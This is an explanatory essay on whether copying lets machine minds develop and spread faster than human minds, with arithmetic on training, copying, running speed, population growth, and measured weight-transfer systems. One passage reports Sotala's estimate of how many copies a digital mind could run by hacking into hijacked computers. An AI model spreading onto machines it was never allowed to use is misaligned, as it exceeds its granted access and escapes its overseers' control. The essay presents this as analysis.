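# Copying speed and the development of machine minds: can they develop faster than biological minds?

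## What it means for a mind to develop, to be copied and to run faster

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) used the term for artificial general intelligence and for mind uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software. The term also covers trained AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which are the nearest thing that exists today. It does not imply that the software is conscious.

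Sotala counted nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades before a person can do productive work, depending on the work. That is somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of the world life expectancy of about 73 years. A digital mind also takes time to produce the first time, but after that its owner can send it over a network as a file and start it on another machine, at whatever level of ability it had already reached.

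How much does that difference speed up the growth of machine intelligence, and how much of the speed-up requires better or more hardware? The answers depend on what "speed" means. It can mean at least four things, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

### Making and using a language model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing AI software and chips together, puts current large models at hundreds of billions to several trillion weights. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, from spelling to programming. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word.

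The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model, which takes large amounts of computation and data, and afterwards fine-tune it, partly on examples that people have labelled by hand. Pre-training starts from more or less random weights. The program predicts the next token of a passage, checks the prediction against the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats these steps over trillions of tokens. The whole continuous computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), say in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference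 Hardware* that a run takes weeks on a supercomputer.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model first processes the whole input at once, then produces output one token at a time. Each new token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the working context changes. It consists of the input, the output so far, and some intermediate results that the chip keeps in memory.

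An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of a model, one translating a contract and the other fixing a program, have the same weights but separate contexts. A machine can hold one set of weights in memory and run many instances from it. Whatever an instance learns while it works stays in its context and is lost when the context is deleted, unless someone saves it or trains a model on it later.

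### What a copy has in common with its original

Copying a file reproduces every bit, so two machines with the same weights hold the same model in a stricter sense than even identical twins have the same mind. Their outputs can still differ, partly because many services deliberately choose each token partly at random. The remaining differences come from rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which in a common 16-bit format produce sums that differ in the last bit when added in two different orders. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, split long sums into pieces, and different GPUs split them differently. This usually does no harm, but it can change a model's answer when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.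 In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one hardware configuration. Under another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

To see how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues switched off random choice and ran four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests a machine handles together). Results varied most for a reasoning model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, so the variation on AIME'24 is probably due more to the test being short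 than to any change in ability. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy on AIME'24 almost disappeared for all four models.

Engineers can also remove most of the effect at its source. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote routines that fix the order of every sum in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. Those layers then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, in all seven cases they tried. They also found that the date in one model's standard prompt could cause divergence. When a test ran past midnight, the new date alone made answers diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. A difference in context can therefore easily matter more than a difference in chips to whether two instances behave alike.

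### How long a person takes

Human development starts with pregnancy, whose typical length changes little over decades. The median length in Sweden stayed at 278 days from 1985 to 2012, according to *Changes in data management contribute to temporal variation in gestational duration distribution*, a study of nearly four million pregnancies.

Schooling takes far longer. A child starting school in 2023 could expect 13.0 years of it worldwide, and 16.5 years in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to the United Nations Development Programme's table *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). A child who starts at six would then leave at about 19 in the first case and at 22 or 23 in the second. Today's adults had 8.8 years on average. Schooling varies widely even among OECD members. OECD's *Education access, participation, and progression* finds that more than 90% of students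 are enrolled for at least 14 years on average, but for only 9 in some countries. Years of attendance are also a crude measure of competence, since a farmer's child may do useful work at twelve and a surgeon may still be in training at thirty.

The brain's wiring keeps changing after most people have left school. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,216 brain scans that trace the fibres connecting brain regions, from people aged zero to 90. They computed 12 measures of how each network is organised and found that the overall pattern of change turns at about nine, 32, 66 and 83. Between nine and 32, the network becomes steadily more integrated, with shorter paths between regions. The trend reverses after 32, which is the strongest of the four turning points. They call the whole period from nine to 32 "adolescence", and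 they limit the claim to Western countries because their data come from the United Kingdom and the United States.

The exact ages are uncertain because the analysis compares people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grow, and because the turning points shift somewhat with the curve that the researchers fit. A person whose wiring is still changing at 30 may also have been good at a job for a decade. Sotala's two to three decades is therefore a better estimate of how long it takes to produce a competent adult than 32 years, which estimates how long the brain keeps developing.

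None of this investment passes directly to anyone else. A brain stores what it learns largely in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. No instrument can read all of these strengths from a living human brain, and they would not fit another person's neurons anyway, because every brain grows its own wiring. Instead, a teacher puts a small part of what she knows into words or demonstrations, and the pupil rebuilds the skill through practice. Books and schools spare the pupil the work of discovery, so calculus, which took generations to work out, takes a year or two to learn. But every pupil still needs that year or two, and skill that nobody managed to put into words is lost when the person who has it dies.

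A model has to learn something only once for all its copies to have it, whereas thirteen years of school educate one person. A commenter on *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, an informal forum post, considers this the advantage that matters. The commenter argues that developers can separate training from running, and can spend heavily on training because they spread the cost across every running instance.

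### Four speeds and the hardware behind them

| Speed | What it measures | Hardware that governs it | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | Calendar time to produce a capable mind for the first time | Training clusters: thousands of chips working on one computation | Two to three decades of growth and education |
| Copying time | Calendar time to place existing weights on other hardware, ready to run | Network links | None |
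| Running speed | How fast a single instance thinks, in tokens per second | Memory bandwidth: how much data the memory delivers to the processor per second | The signalling speed of neurons |
| Population growth | The rate at which the number of instances that can run at once increases | The stock of chips | Births and survival |

Developing, being copied and running faster are easier to tell apart with an example. Alder, a hypothetical model, has 400 billion weights of two bytes each, which makes a file of 800 gigabytes.

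Suppose Alder's training run needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer owns a cluster of 20,000 chips that together manage 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives five million seconds, or 58 days. A cluster twice the size would at best halve that, and in practice would do a little worse, since the chips have to keep exchanging results. The development time is longer than the run. It also includes gathering the data, the experiments that came to nothing, the labelling and the testing, and a bigger cluster shortens only some of these. (Real training runs vary a good deal in length.)

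Copying Alder means moving 6.4 trillion bits. A link with a bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second carries them in 64 seconds, and an ordinary one-gigabit office line takes just under two hours. Latency, the delay before the first bit arrives, is a fraction of a second even across an ocean, which is negligible for a file this size. These times cover only transmission, while real copying also involves reading the file from storage and loading it into the chips' memory. Copying time does not depend on training time, so Alder would take just as long to copy if it had trained for ten years instead of 58 days.

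Running speed depends on how fast the machine can move the model's weights from memory to the processor. *A3C3* explains that it has to do this for every token, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Suppose Alder runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, a generation whose memory dates from 2022. At the top memory speeds that Ma and Patterson list, the eight chips together read about 33 terabytes per second, enough to read Alder's 800 gigabytes of weights 41 times. One instance of Alder can therefore write at most 41 tokens, or about 30 words, per second. Eight chips of the 2026 Rubin generation would raise the limit to about 164 tokens per second. Real machines are slower than these limits because the chips also have to read the context and wait for messages from one another. But many current models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them faster than this calculation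 suggests.

This is the speed that most clearly depends on progress in hardware, and in particular on memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson note that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Brains cannot be upgraded in this way. According to the same forum post, the delay at each synapse, the junction between two neurons, is 0.5 to 1 millisecond, and a signal travels along a nerve fibre at about 100 metres per second.

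The number of instances of a machine mind depends mainly on how many chips are available. One pass through the weights can serve a batch of instances, so suppose that each eight-chip machine can run 50 instances of Alder before their contexts fill its memory. The cluster that trained Alder has 2,500 such machines, enough for 125,000 instances. If every machine that has received the file passes it on over its own 100-gigabit link, the number of copies doubles every 64 seconds, and 12 doublings cover the cluster in about 13 minutes. No human population has ever grown that fast. Once every machine has a copy and is running as many instances as it can, the owner can add more only by getting more chips or by finding software that fits more instances on each one. If the stock of chips doubles in a year, the number of instances also doubles in a year, however quickly the file can be copied. Sotala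 made the same general point that food and medicine are the main limits on a human population, while available hardware is the main limit on a digital one.

Running an instance faster also has a different effect from adding more instances. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month every year, whatever the task. The benefit of extra instances depends on how far the task can be divided. Under Amdahl's law, which he cites, if a fraction f of a job can be shared among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n). For a job that is 90% divisible, a thousand instances of Alder give a speed-up of just under ten, and a million give barely more. A single instance running ten times as fast would do slightly better than the thousand. However, the law assumes a job of fixed size. Sotala also notes, citing the computer scientist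 John Gustafson, that when there is more data to work through, the part of a problem that grows is usually the divisible part. A large population may therefore take on bigger problems even where it cannot finish a given one any sooner.

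## The theoretical arguments that copying gives machines an advantage

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He expected them to overtake people before long, and pointed out that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. A machine that lasts can keep learning, but this advantage comes from durability, and a machine that was never copied would have it too. Later writers added the claim that one machine's skill could be copied to thousands of others.

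### The argument as premises

Most later versions of the argument rest on the same four premises:

1. A digital mind's skills exist as data.
2. Computers can copy data quickly and exactly.
3. Hardware is available to run the copies.
4. More copies, or newer ones, do more useful work.

Therefore, machine capability can grow faster than human capability.

The premise that a digital mind's skills exist as data is conceptual. Such a mind runs as software, so everything it can do depends on its program, its stored numbers and any tools its owner connects to it. The premise that copies are exact also follows from the nature of digital storage, although rounding can make their outputs differ. The speed of copying has to be measured. The premises about hardware and useful work are also empirical, and either could be false. There might be too few chips, or ten thousand extra copies might have nothing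 worthwhile to do.

The conclusion compares machines with people, so it also needs the premise that human capability cannot grow or spread as quickly by some other route, which writers often leave unstated. The conclusion is also weak, because it would hold even if machine capability grew rapidly for a month and then stalled. Estimating how much faster machine capability can grow, or for how long, requires quantifying the hardware and the useful work.

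### More minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) worked out how copying would affect a labour market. He supposed that designing an intelligence from scratch might be harder than copying one. Engineers might learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its inputs. They could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting model on a computer. He compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

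An upload made this way has the skills of the adult it came from. Nobody has to raise its copies or train them for a profession, so Hanson concluded that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies, if someone paid the factories. In one of his examples, an upload who works as a contract lawyer might agree to make a copy if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it has to repay a loan for its hardware out of its wages. She can keep making copies as long as that remains true. If even a few uploads reason like this, the wages of contract lawyers soon fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

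The copies would still have some learning to do. Hanson notes that every job is a little different and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A copied lawyer would know contract law on her first day but not the firm's clients. Hanson also doubts that uploads running much faster than people would be worth the extra hardware at first, since most of the colleagues and physical processes they worked with would still go at a human pace.

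The same reasoning applies to AI that engineers design. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, quote a slogan for it: "instant intelligence; just add hardware!" The intelligence is instant only once the first mind exists, because copying does not shorten the original's development. In Hanson's scenario, every upload starts out as a person who took decades to grow up. Copying lowers the cost of each worker after the first. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Parents pay that again for every child, whereas each further copy of a digital mind costs only its hardware.

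Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that population changes that take people several centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. For example, a population that grows by 1% a year needs about 230 years to become ten times as large, while one that doubles every year needs a little over three. Their claim depends on digital minds being able to double in number that often.

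### Newer minds

Copying can also replace minds without increasing their number. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately start a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware, whereas people need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". They expect economic pressure to make such replacement very frequent, because a newer edition earns more from the same machine. Most minds would then have mature abilities but be only days or months old. Sotala, following Shulman, describes a variant for uploads that get tired. An employer saves an upload while it is rested and motivated, runs a copy until it tires, then deletes that copy and starts another from the saved version.

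Replacing existing AIs with copies of a better one needs no additional chips, so it can continue after the hardware is full. Muehlhauser and Salamon give the example of one AI becoming 10% better than the rest. Its owner can copy it over all the others, so that the whole hardware base works 10% better, whereas education improves only the person who receives it.

Alder, the hypothetical model from the previous section, was trained on a cluster of 2,500 machines that can run 125,000 instances of it. If its developer finds a change that makes each instance 10% more productive on the same hardware, sending the new weights to every machine takes about 13 minutes. The cluster then does as much work as 137,500 of the old instances. A firm with 125,000 employees might get the same 10% gain from a 40-hour course, but the course would take up five million working hours, or 2,500 person-years. With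 100 teachers and classes of 20, the firm would need more than a year to train everyone, and it would also have to teach every new recruit.

The 10% has to be a gain in work done per machine. If the new version of Alder did slightly better work but needed twice as much memory, the owner could run only half as many instances on the same machines and would be worse off.

The example also leaves out the time it takes to find the improvement, which copying does not shorten. If researchers find one such improvement a year, both workforces can improve by 10% a year. The firm's employees are about a year behind and spend 2% of their working time in class, but they do not fall further behind. If researchers found one a month, the employees would spend almost a quarter of their working hours on courses, and one a week would take up all of their working hours. The cluster could take in an improvement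 every week with about 11 hours of transmission a year. Fast copying therefore raises the limit on how quickly a workforce can absorb improvements, but this makes little difference until improvements come quickly.

Improvements in AI might come quickly if the copies themselves did the research. Muehlhauser and Salamon think there is a good chance that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates sharply. Whether the loop would accelerate or die out depends on how much additional research each round of improvement yields, which can't be determined from arguments about copying alone.

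### Copying a whole mind and copying one skill

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that machines would download skills and knowledge from other machines, and eventually from people too. He considered fast sharing of knowledge perhaps the most important of the advantages he listed for machine intelligence. His Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) uses French as an example. A person who learns French cannot download it to someone else, but he argues that a machine could immediately share what it learned with billions of others.

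The French example involves adding a skill to a mind that already knows other things, which is different from copying a complete mind onto an empty machine. Suppose that another company's model speaks French and Alder does not. Copying that model onto Alder's machines would bring French but delete everything Alder knew that the other model did not. Moving French alone is much harder, because separately trained models store similar knowledge in different numbers, much as two brains store it in different wiring. Sotala therefore adds a condition that Kurzweil leaves out: digital minds can share skills to the extent that the skills come in separate modules. He suggests that, at the extreme, a whole population could rely on a few shared modules and learn very little individually.

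The obstacle may be smaller for copies of the same model, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that models with identical weights can pool what each of them learns. But the basic argument requires only that computers can copy whole minds, and they can copy any trained model stored as a file.

### A copy adds numbers but not ability

Adding more minds of the same kind does not help with problems that need a better mind. A thousand copies of someone who cannot follow a proof probably cannot follow it either. Sotala discusses a related objection by James Bach, who argues that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, artificial minds would give organisations more power of a kind they already have.

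Sotala replies that an organisation gains less from its members than a group of digital minds could. Hiring more people lets an organisation pursue more lines of thought at once but does not make anyone think faster. Organisations also tend to become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can divert them to their own ends. Copies that shared the same goals and had no self-interest would avoid those last two problems.

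Besides copying, that last step requires someone to build minds without self-interest, or to find people whose uploads would act that way. Hanson, who had uploaded humans in mind, thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. Copies agree about everything when they are made, but have separate experiences from then on.

Copies can also help someone find a more able mind. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, changes each in a different way, tests them over a long period and deletes those that are no better. Nobody can run that experiment on a person. It succeeds only if some of the changes help and the tests can detect the improvement, and it takes up hardware that could do other work.

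The seriousness of the objection therefore depends on the job. It matters little where the original already does the work well and there is plenty more of it to do, but much more in research, where the best mind available may not be good enough and copies may all make the same mistake. Hanson concedes that copies of one person would think alike and might do badly in trades that reward creativity, though he believes a large number of standardised workers could be an advantage in contract law. Adding copies also speeds up a job less when the work does not divide well among many workers, as Amdahl's law describes.

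### People copy knowledge too

Human capability may not have to spread slowly, because people can share knowledge without copying brains. A printer can make a million copies of a textbook, and an online lecture can reach a million people the same day. When a chemist publishes a better way to make a drug, other chemists can use it within hours.

Kurzweil answers that language is a very slow way to share knowledge compared with what machines can do. Sotala adds that people often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words, whereas copies of one mind would have very similar concepts. The size of the advantage depends on the kind of knowledge. Language conveys a formula or a recipe with hardly any loss, so a machine that receives it as a file gains only a little time over a person who reads it. But people can't become fluent in French or skilled at surgery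 just by reading, so copying these skills saves a machine years. Machines also benefit from human culture, since developers train language models on what people have written. Both people and machines can therefore learn a new method from a chemistry journal, but only other copies of a model can receive a skill stored in its weights.

People can use copied software too. If a firm installs a better design program on every engineer's computer, they all become more productive within a day, much as all the instances of Alder did. Hanson allowed that people with computers might be many times more productive than people without them. Digital minds should therefore be compared with people who have the best tools available, and those tools may improve as fast as the minds do. Digital minds then have an advantage only in the part of the work that still requires a mind.

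### Minds that nobody knows how to modify

Most accounts of digital minds assume that someone, perhaps the mind itself, can understand how the mind works and improve it. But intelligence might be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. Sotala takes this possibility seriously and cites Loosemore's argument that there may be no way to derive a mind's overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow. Improving a mind would then mean trying many related designs, which is slow but not impossible.

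On Sotala's account, minds that resist modification would lose much of the advantage he expects from skill transfer, perfect co-operation and superior communication. They would keep the advantage of copying, which depends on having enough hardware. In Hanson's scenario, engineers could copy a brain model without understanding it, and the resulting upload could then improve by studying, as humans do. If one upload spent two years learning accountancy, her owner could then copy her and have as many accountants as there were machines to run them. Hanson expected something like this in trades where no upload had experience, with investors lending money to copies who set out to learn them.

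Replacing old minds with newer ones therefore requires a mind that can learn, which is much easier to obtain than one that someone can redesign. However, Hanson speculates that uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience. Investors would then pay to train copies saved at a younger age.

### Hardware and hardware overhang

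Every copy needs hardware to run on, which someone has to build. Shulman and Bostrom answer that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Suppose an eight-chip machine running 50 instances of Alder costs $400,000 and lasts five years, and each instance earns $16,000 a year after electricity. The machine would pay for itself in six months. An owner who spent all the earnings on more machines could at least double the number of machines every six months, if factories could meet the demand.

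The earnings would fall as the number of copies grew. Once an instance of Alder earns only $1,600 a year, the machine takes its full five years to pay for itself, and there is no reason to build another. Demand for the work therefore limits growth, even if factories could build more machines.

An owner can also run copies on machines that already exist, and Sotala estimates how far a digital mind could spread by hacking into them. He cites a study that found networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers. He also cites Folding@home, a volunteer computing project in which 290,000 machines together performed roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3.4 billion each. If personal computers became a hundred times faster and a mind needed 10¹³ FLOP per second, a network of 350,000 could run about 12,000 copies.

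The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation a mind needs. Sotala cites estimates for artificial general intelligence of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would allow 1.2 million and 1,200 copies respectively. For an upload he cites 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, and the whole network could not run even one at normal human speed. The calculation is also generous because each copy, at 10¹³ FLOP per second, would occupy about 29 home computers, and the connections between them are much slower than those inside a data centre.

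Hardware overhang means that far more hardware exists than the first digital minds need. It arises when software develops more slowly than hardware, so that chips that could run a digital mind accumulate for years before anyone knows how to write one. Once someone does, copies can spread through the existing chips as fast as the network can carry them.

Suppose two million suitable chips exist when Alder's developer finishes training it, and the stock grows by 50% a year. Those chips make up 250,000 machines, enough to run 12.5 million instances. Owners could fill the machines within days if they were willing to stop the chips' existing work. If only the 20,000 chips of the training cluster existed, the population would start at 125,000 and take more than 11 years to reach 12.5 million at the same growth rate. The overhang produces one large jump, after which the stock of chips limits growth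 as before.

Training tends to create a small overhang, because the cluster that trained a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends. Uploads might have no such overhang. Judged by arithmetic alone, Alder's training cluster could run eight uploads at the lowest estimate Sotala cites, but at the highest estimate a single upload would need more than a million such clusters.

Hanson used similar reasoning to argue against delaying uploads. He argued that computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held the technology back, so the transition would be more sudden, and billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He assumes that hardware improves at the same pace whether or not anyone can run digital minds on it. That is reasonable if people buy computers mainly for other purposes. But if manufacturers build chips mainly to train and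 run AI, delaying the software reduces demand for chips, and the overhang grows more slowly or not at all.

Sotala concludes that the faster hardware advances, the faster digital minds could gain on people. He thinks a pause in hardware progress would protect people only briefly. Even if digital minds were stuck at roughly the human level, a later breakthrough could give them a decisive advantage, and nobody can assume that brains are close to the physical limits of computation. He cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He accepts that a mind might become superintelligent within hours or weeks, but thinks that debates over this possibility distract from slower scenarios, such as digital minds remaining relatively weak for years until new hardware or software suddenly makes them much more powerful.

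## How long it takes to copy a model, as measured

The argument from copying assumes that computers can copy a mind quickly. How quickly depends on two things:

copying time = size of the weights / bandwidth + time for loading and set-up

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection, 2.2 hours over a one-gigabit line, and 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, the kind data centres now attach to a single AI chip. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes twice as long.

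Loading and set-up include everything else, such as reading the weights from a disk, rearranging them into the layout the receiving machine uses, and preparing that machine to run. Faster links do not shorten these steps, which can take longer than the transmission on the best networks.

Most published timings come from engineers who train models by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, one group of GPUs adjusts the weights while another runs the model on practice problems. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second group needs a new copy of the weights every few minutes to tens of minutes. These GPUs often sit idle until the copy arrives, so companies have a financial reason to make copying fast.

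### A trillion weights in about a second

In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2026) sent the trillion weights of the model Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 GPUs that run the model. Each GPU had 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The transfer took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size on earlier systems.

If 128 links each carry an equal part of one copy, transmission alone takes 0.16 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to preparation. In a profile of one GPU, the process took 1,233 milliseconds, including 518 reassembling weights that the training software had split across several GPUs, 357 waiting for other GPUs, 184 moving weights out of main memory and 88 rounding them from two bytes to one. Transmission ran alongside these steps and added at most 42 milliseconds. Two smaller models, with 671 billion and 235 billion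 weights, took 1.2 to 2 seconds, so sending less did not save time.

These speeds depend on remote direct memory access, or RDMA. In ordinary networking, a program gives its data to the operating system, which copies it and passes it to the network card, and the receiving computer does the same in reverse. With RDMA, the receiving computer sets aside a region of memory in advance and sends its address to the other computer. The sender's network card can then write into that region without either operating system handling the data. The cards can also access GPU memory directly, so the weights need not pass through main memory.

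Ye and colleagues timed the transfer of 40 gigabytes between two eight-GPU machines. It took 32 seconds with a widely used shared-storage program and about 0.2 seconds by direct transfer.

In *Laminar*, Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that copying through storage was similarly slow. For a model with 32 billion weights, converting a four-gigabyte piece into a form that the storage system could accept took about eight seconds, and moving it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20 seconds. At that rate, a trillion one-byte weights sent one piece after another would take between 75 minutes and two hours. Even with a faster network, the conversion alone would take more than half an hour.

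### Why many links beat one

Many training programs gather the whole model onto one GPU and send it out from there, so all the data passes through that GPU's network connection while hundreds of others sit idle. Licker and colleagues had every training GPU send its own part directly to the GPUs that needed it. At 400 gigabits per second each, 128 links can together carry 51 terabits per second.

Direct sending becomes less effective as the number of copies grows, because every new copy draws on the same senders. The receivers can relieve them by passing on what they have already received. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, give a formula for the least time that such a transfer can take:

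T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v)

Here M is the size of the model and B_T is the combined outgoing bandwidth of the senders. M_v is the part of the model that a receiving server needs, and B_v is that server's incoming bandwidth. The senders must send one complete copy, and each receiving server must receive its own part. The minimum time is the longer of these two transfer times, and the formula does not include the number of copies.

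They tested their system on servers that each had eight H100 GPUs and 400 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, and stored each weight in two bytes. They report results as multiples of the minimum time. The times in seconds below are calculated from those multiples and the hardware, assuming each copy's servers share its weights equally.

| Model | File size | Servers | Copies made | Minimum time | Measured time |
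|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 16 billion weights | 32 GB | 2 | 1 | 0.08 s | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 61 GB | 4 | 2 | 0.15 s | 0.18 s |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 470 GB | 16 | 2 | 0.29 s | 0.50 s |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 2,050 GB | 64 | 8 | 1.28 s | 2.7 s |

The largest model's copying time is furthest from its minimum, partly because the model leaves less than five gigabytes free on each GPU for data in transit, so it must be sent in more rounds. The standard broadcast method took 3.57 seconds to copy the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same servers, about twenty times as long.

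*When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competing system, ShardFly, tested on up to 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs with half as much network bandwidth per server. It updated five models of 16 to 62 gigabytes in 0.098 to 0.374 seconds. Making one copy of the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 took 0.33 seconds, and making two to six copies took only 0.41 to 0.46 seconds. Cutting each weight from two bytes to one nearly halved the time, as the formula predicts when transmission is the bottleneck.

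Each team tested its own system on hardware and settings that it chose, which tends to make the results look better. But Xiao and colleagues also ran WeightBridge on their own machines, where it transferred Qwen3's 61 gigabytes in about half a second, around 1.6 times as long as the network alone would need. Jiang and colleagues measured 1.18 times for the same model, but the difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

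Receivers can also start forwarding data before they have all of it. Sheng and colleagues arrange machines in a chain and cut the model into small chunks, and each machine passes on each chunk as it arrives. If one link takes time T to carry the whole model, and there are k chunks, the last of n receivers has a complete copy after T × (k + n − 1) / k. With enough chunks, this is barely longer than T. In their test, a model with 72 billion weights reached 127 machines in under 1.6 seconds.

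This makes the earlier estimate for Alder, the hypothetical model with an 800-gigabyte file, look pessimistic. Filling its cluster took 13 minutes because each machine waited for the complete file before passing it on. If the file were passed along in 10,000 chunks, a chain of 2,500 machines on the same 100-gigabit links would finish in about 80 seconds.

### Copies between distant sites

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that links between regions and between cloud providers typically carry only 1 to 10 gigabits per second. It gives 1.3 seconds for sending a 16-gigabyte model at 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit, the same times the formula gives with no set-up time. Sending a trillion one-byte weights would take 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit. A dedicated 80-gigabit link between two data centres would carry them in 100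 seconds.

The weights need to cross the slow long-distance link only once per site, because machines at the far end can then copy from one another. Ye and colleagues avoided repeated transfers over this link, which cut the waiting time of GPUs in a second data centre by a factor of up to 19.

A sender can reduce the data much further if the receiver already has the previous version. Ruan and colleagues compared the weights of several models before and after a single step of reinforcement learning, and found that only about 1% to 3% had changed. Many of the adjustments in each step are so small that they disappear when the computer rounds the weights to 16 bits. For a model with eight billion weights, sending only the changes reduced the data by a factor of 79, from 16 gigabytes to about 200 megabytes, and the receiver still ended up with exactly the same weights as the sender. A one-gigabit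 line carries 200 megabytes in 1.6 seconds.

In their tests, with models of 4 to 14 billion weights on machines in up to four regions, training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) applies the same idea to a model with 30 billion weights. Its figures for transfers between clusters are weaker evidence because they are sums of separate times for preparing, uploading and downloading the changes, not timings of complete transfers.

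This method makes it faster to replace an old mind with a newer one, but a machine that has never held the model still needs the whole file. The saving applies to versions one training step apart. Small changes add up over thousands of steps, so an edition released after months of further training would probably differ from the last one in far more than 3% of its weights.

### Starting a server from storage

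The fastest times don't include starting a server. The receiving GPUs already had their software running and memory set aside for the weights, and the senders had already computed which GPU would send what. Xiao and colleagues exclude start-up from their measurements, and when they added new instances during a run, loading the model took most of the time. Even with servers already running, an update during a full training run took 1.03 to 1.26 seconds, because the servers also had to pause their current work and resume it afterwards.

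Reading the weights from a disk can take longer than sending them. If a server's drives deliver 10 gigabytes per second, reading a trillion one-byte weights takes 100 seconds, five times as long as sending them over a 400-gigabit link. Splitting the file among ten servers, each with its own drives, cuts the reading time to 10 seconds. The server also has to start its software and prepare its memory, so a cold start probably takes minutes, although this estimate is much less certain than the measurements for servers already running.

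An owner can avoid reading weights from disk by copying them from machines that are already running the model. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with cheap rented GPUs that the cloud provider can take back at any moment. A newly rented machine pulls the current weights over the network and can begin work partway through a training step, even if it is in another region. Such machines are often available for only a few hours, according to Ruan and colleagues, so they would be much less useful if installing a model took an hour.

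### Whether copying is getting faster

RDMA network bandwidth grows by about 24% a year, according to Jiang and colleagues. So the time to copy a model over one link falls only if model files grow more slowly than that.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K2, from 2025, has 1.03 trillion weights, normally stored at one byte each, so its file is about three times as large. The number of weights grew by roughly 42% a year between the two models, but file size grew by only 24% a year, the same rate as link speeds. On this comparison, the time to copy a model over one link has stayed about the same. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, though, and most leading companies no longer publish the size of their models. Developers also cannot keep halving the bytes per weight for long. After that, if the number of weights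 and link speeds keep growing at the same rates, copying over one link will take about 15% longer each year.

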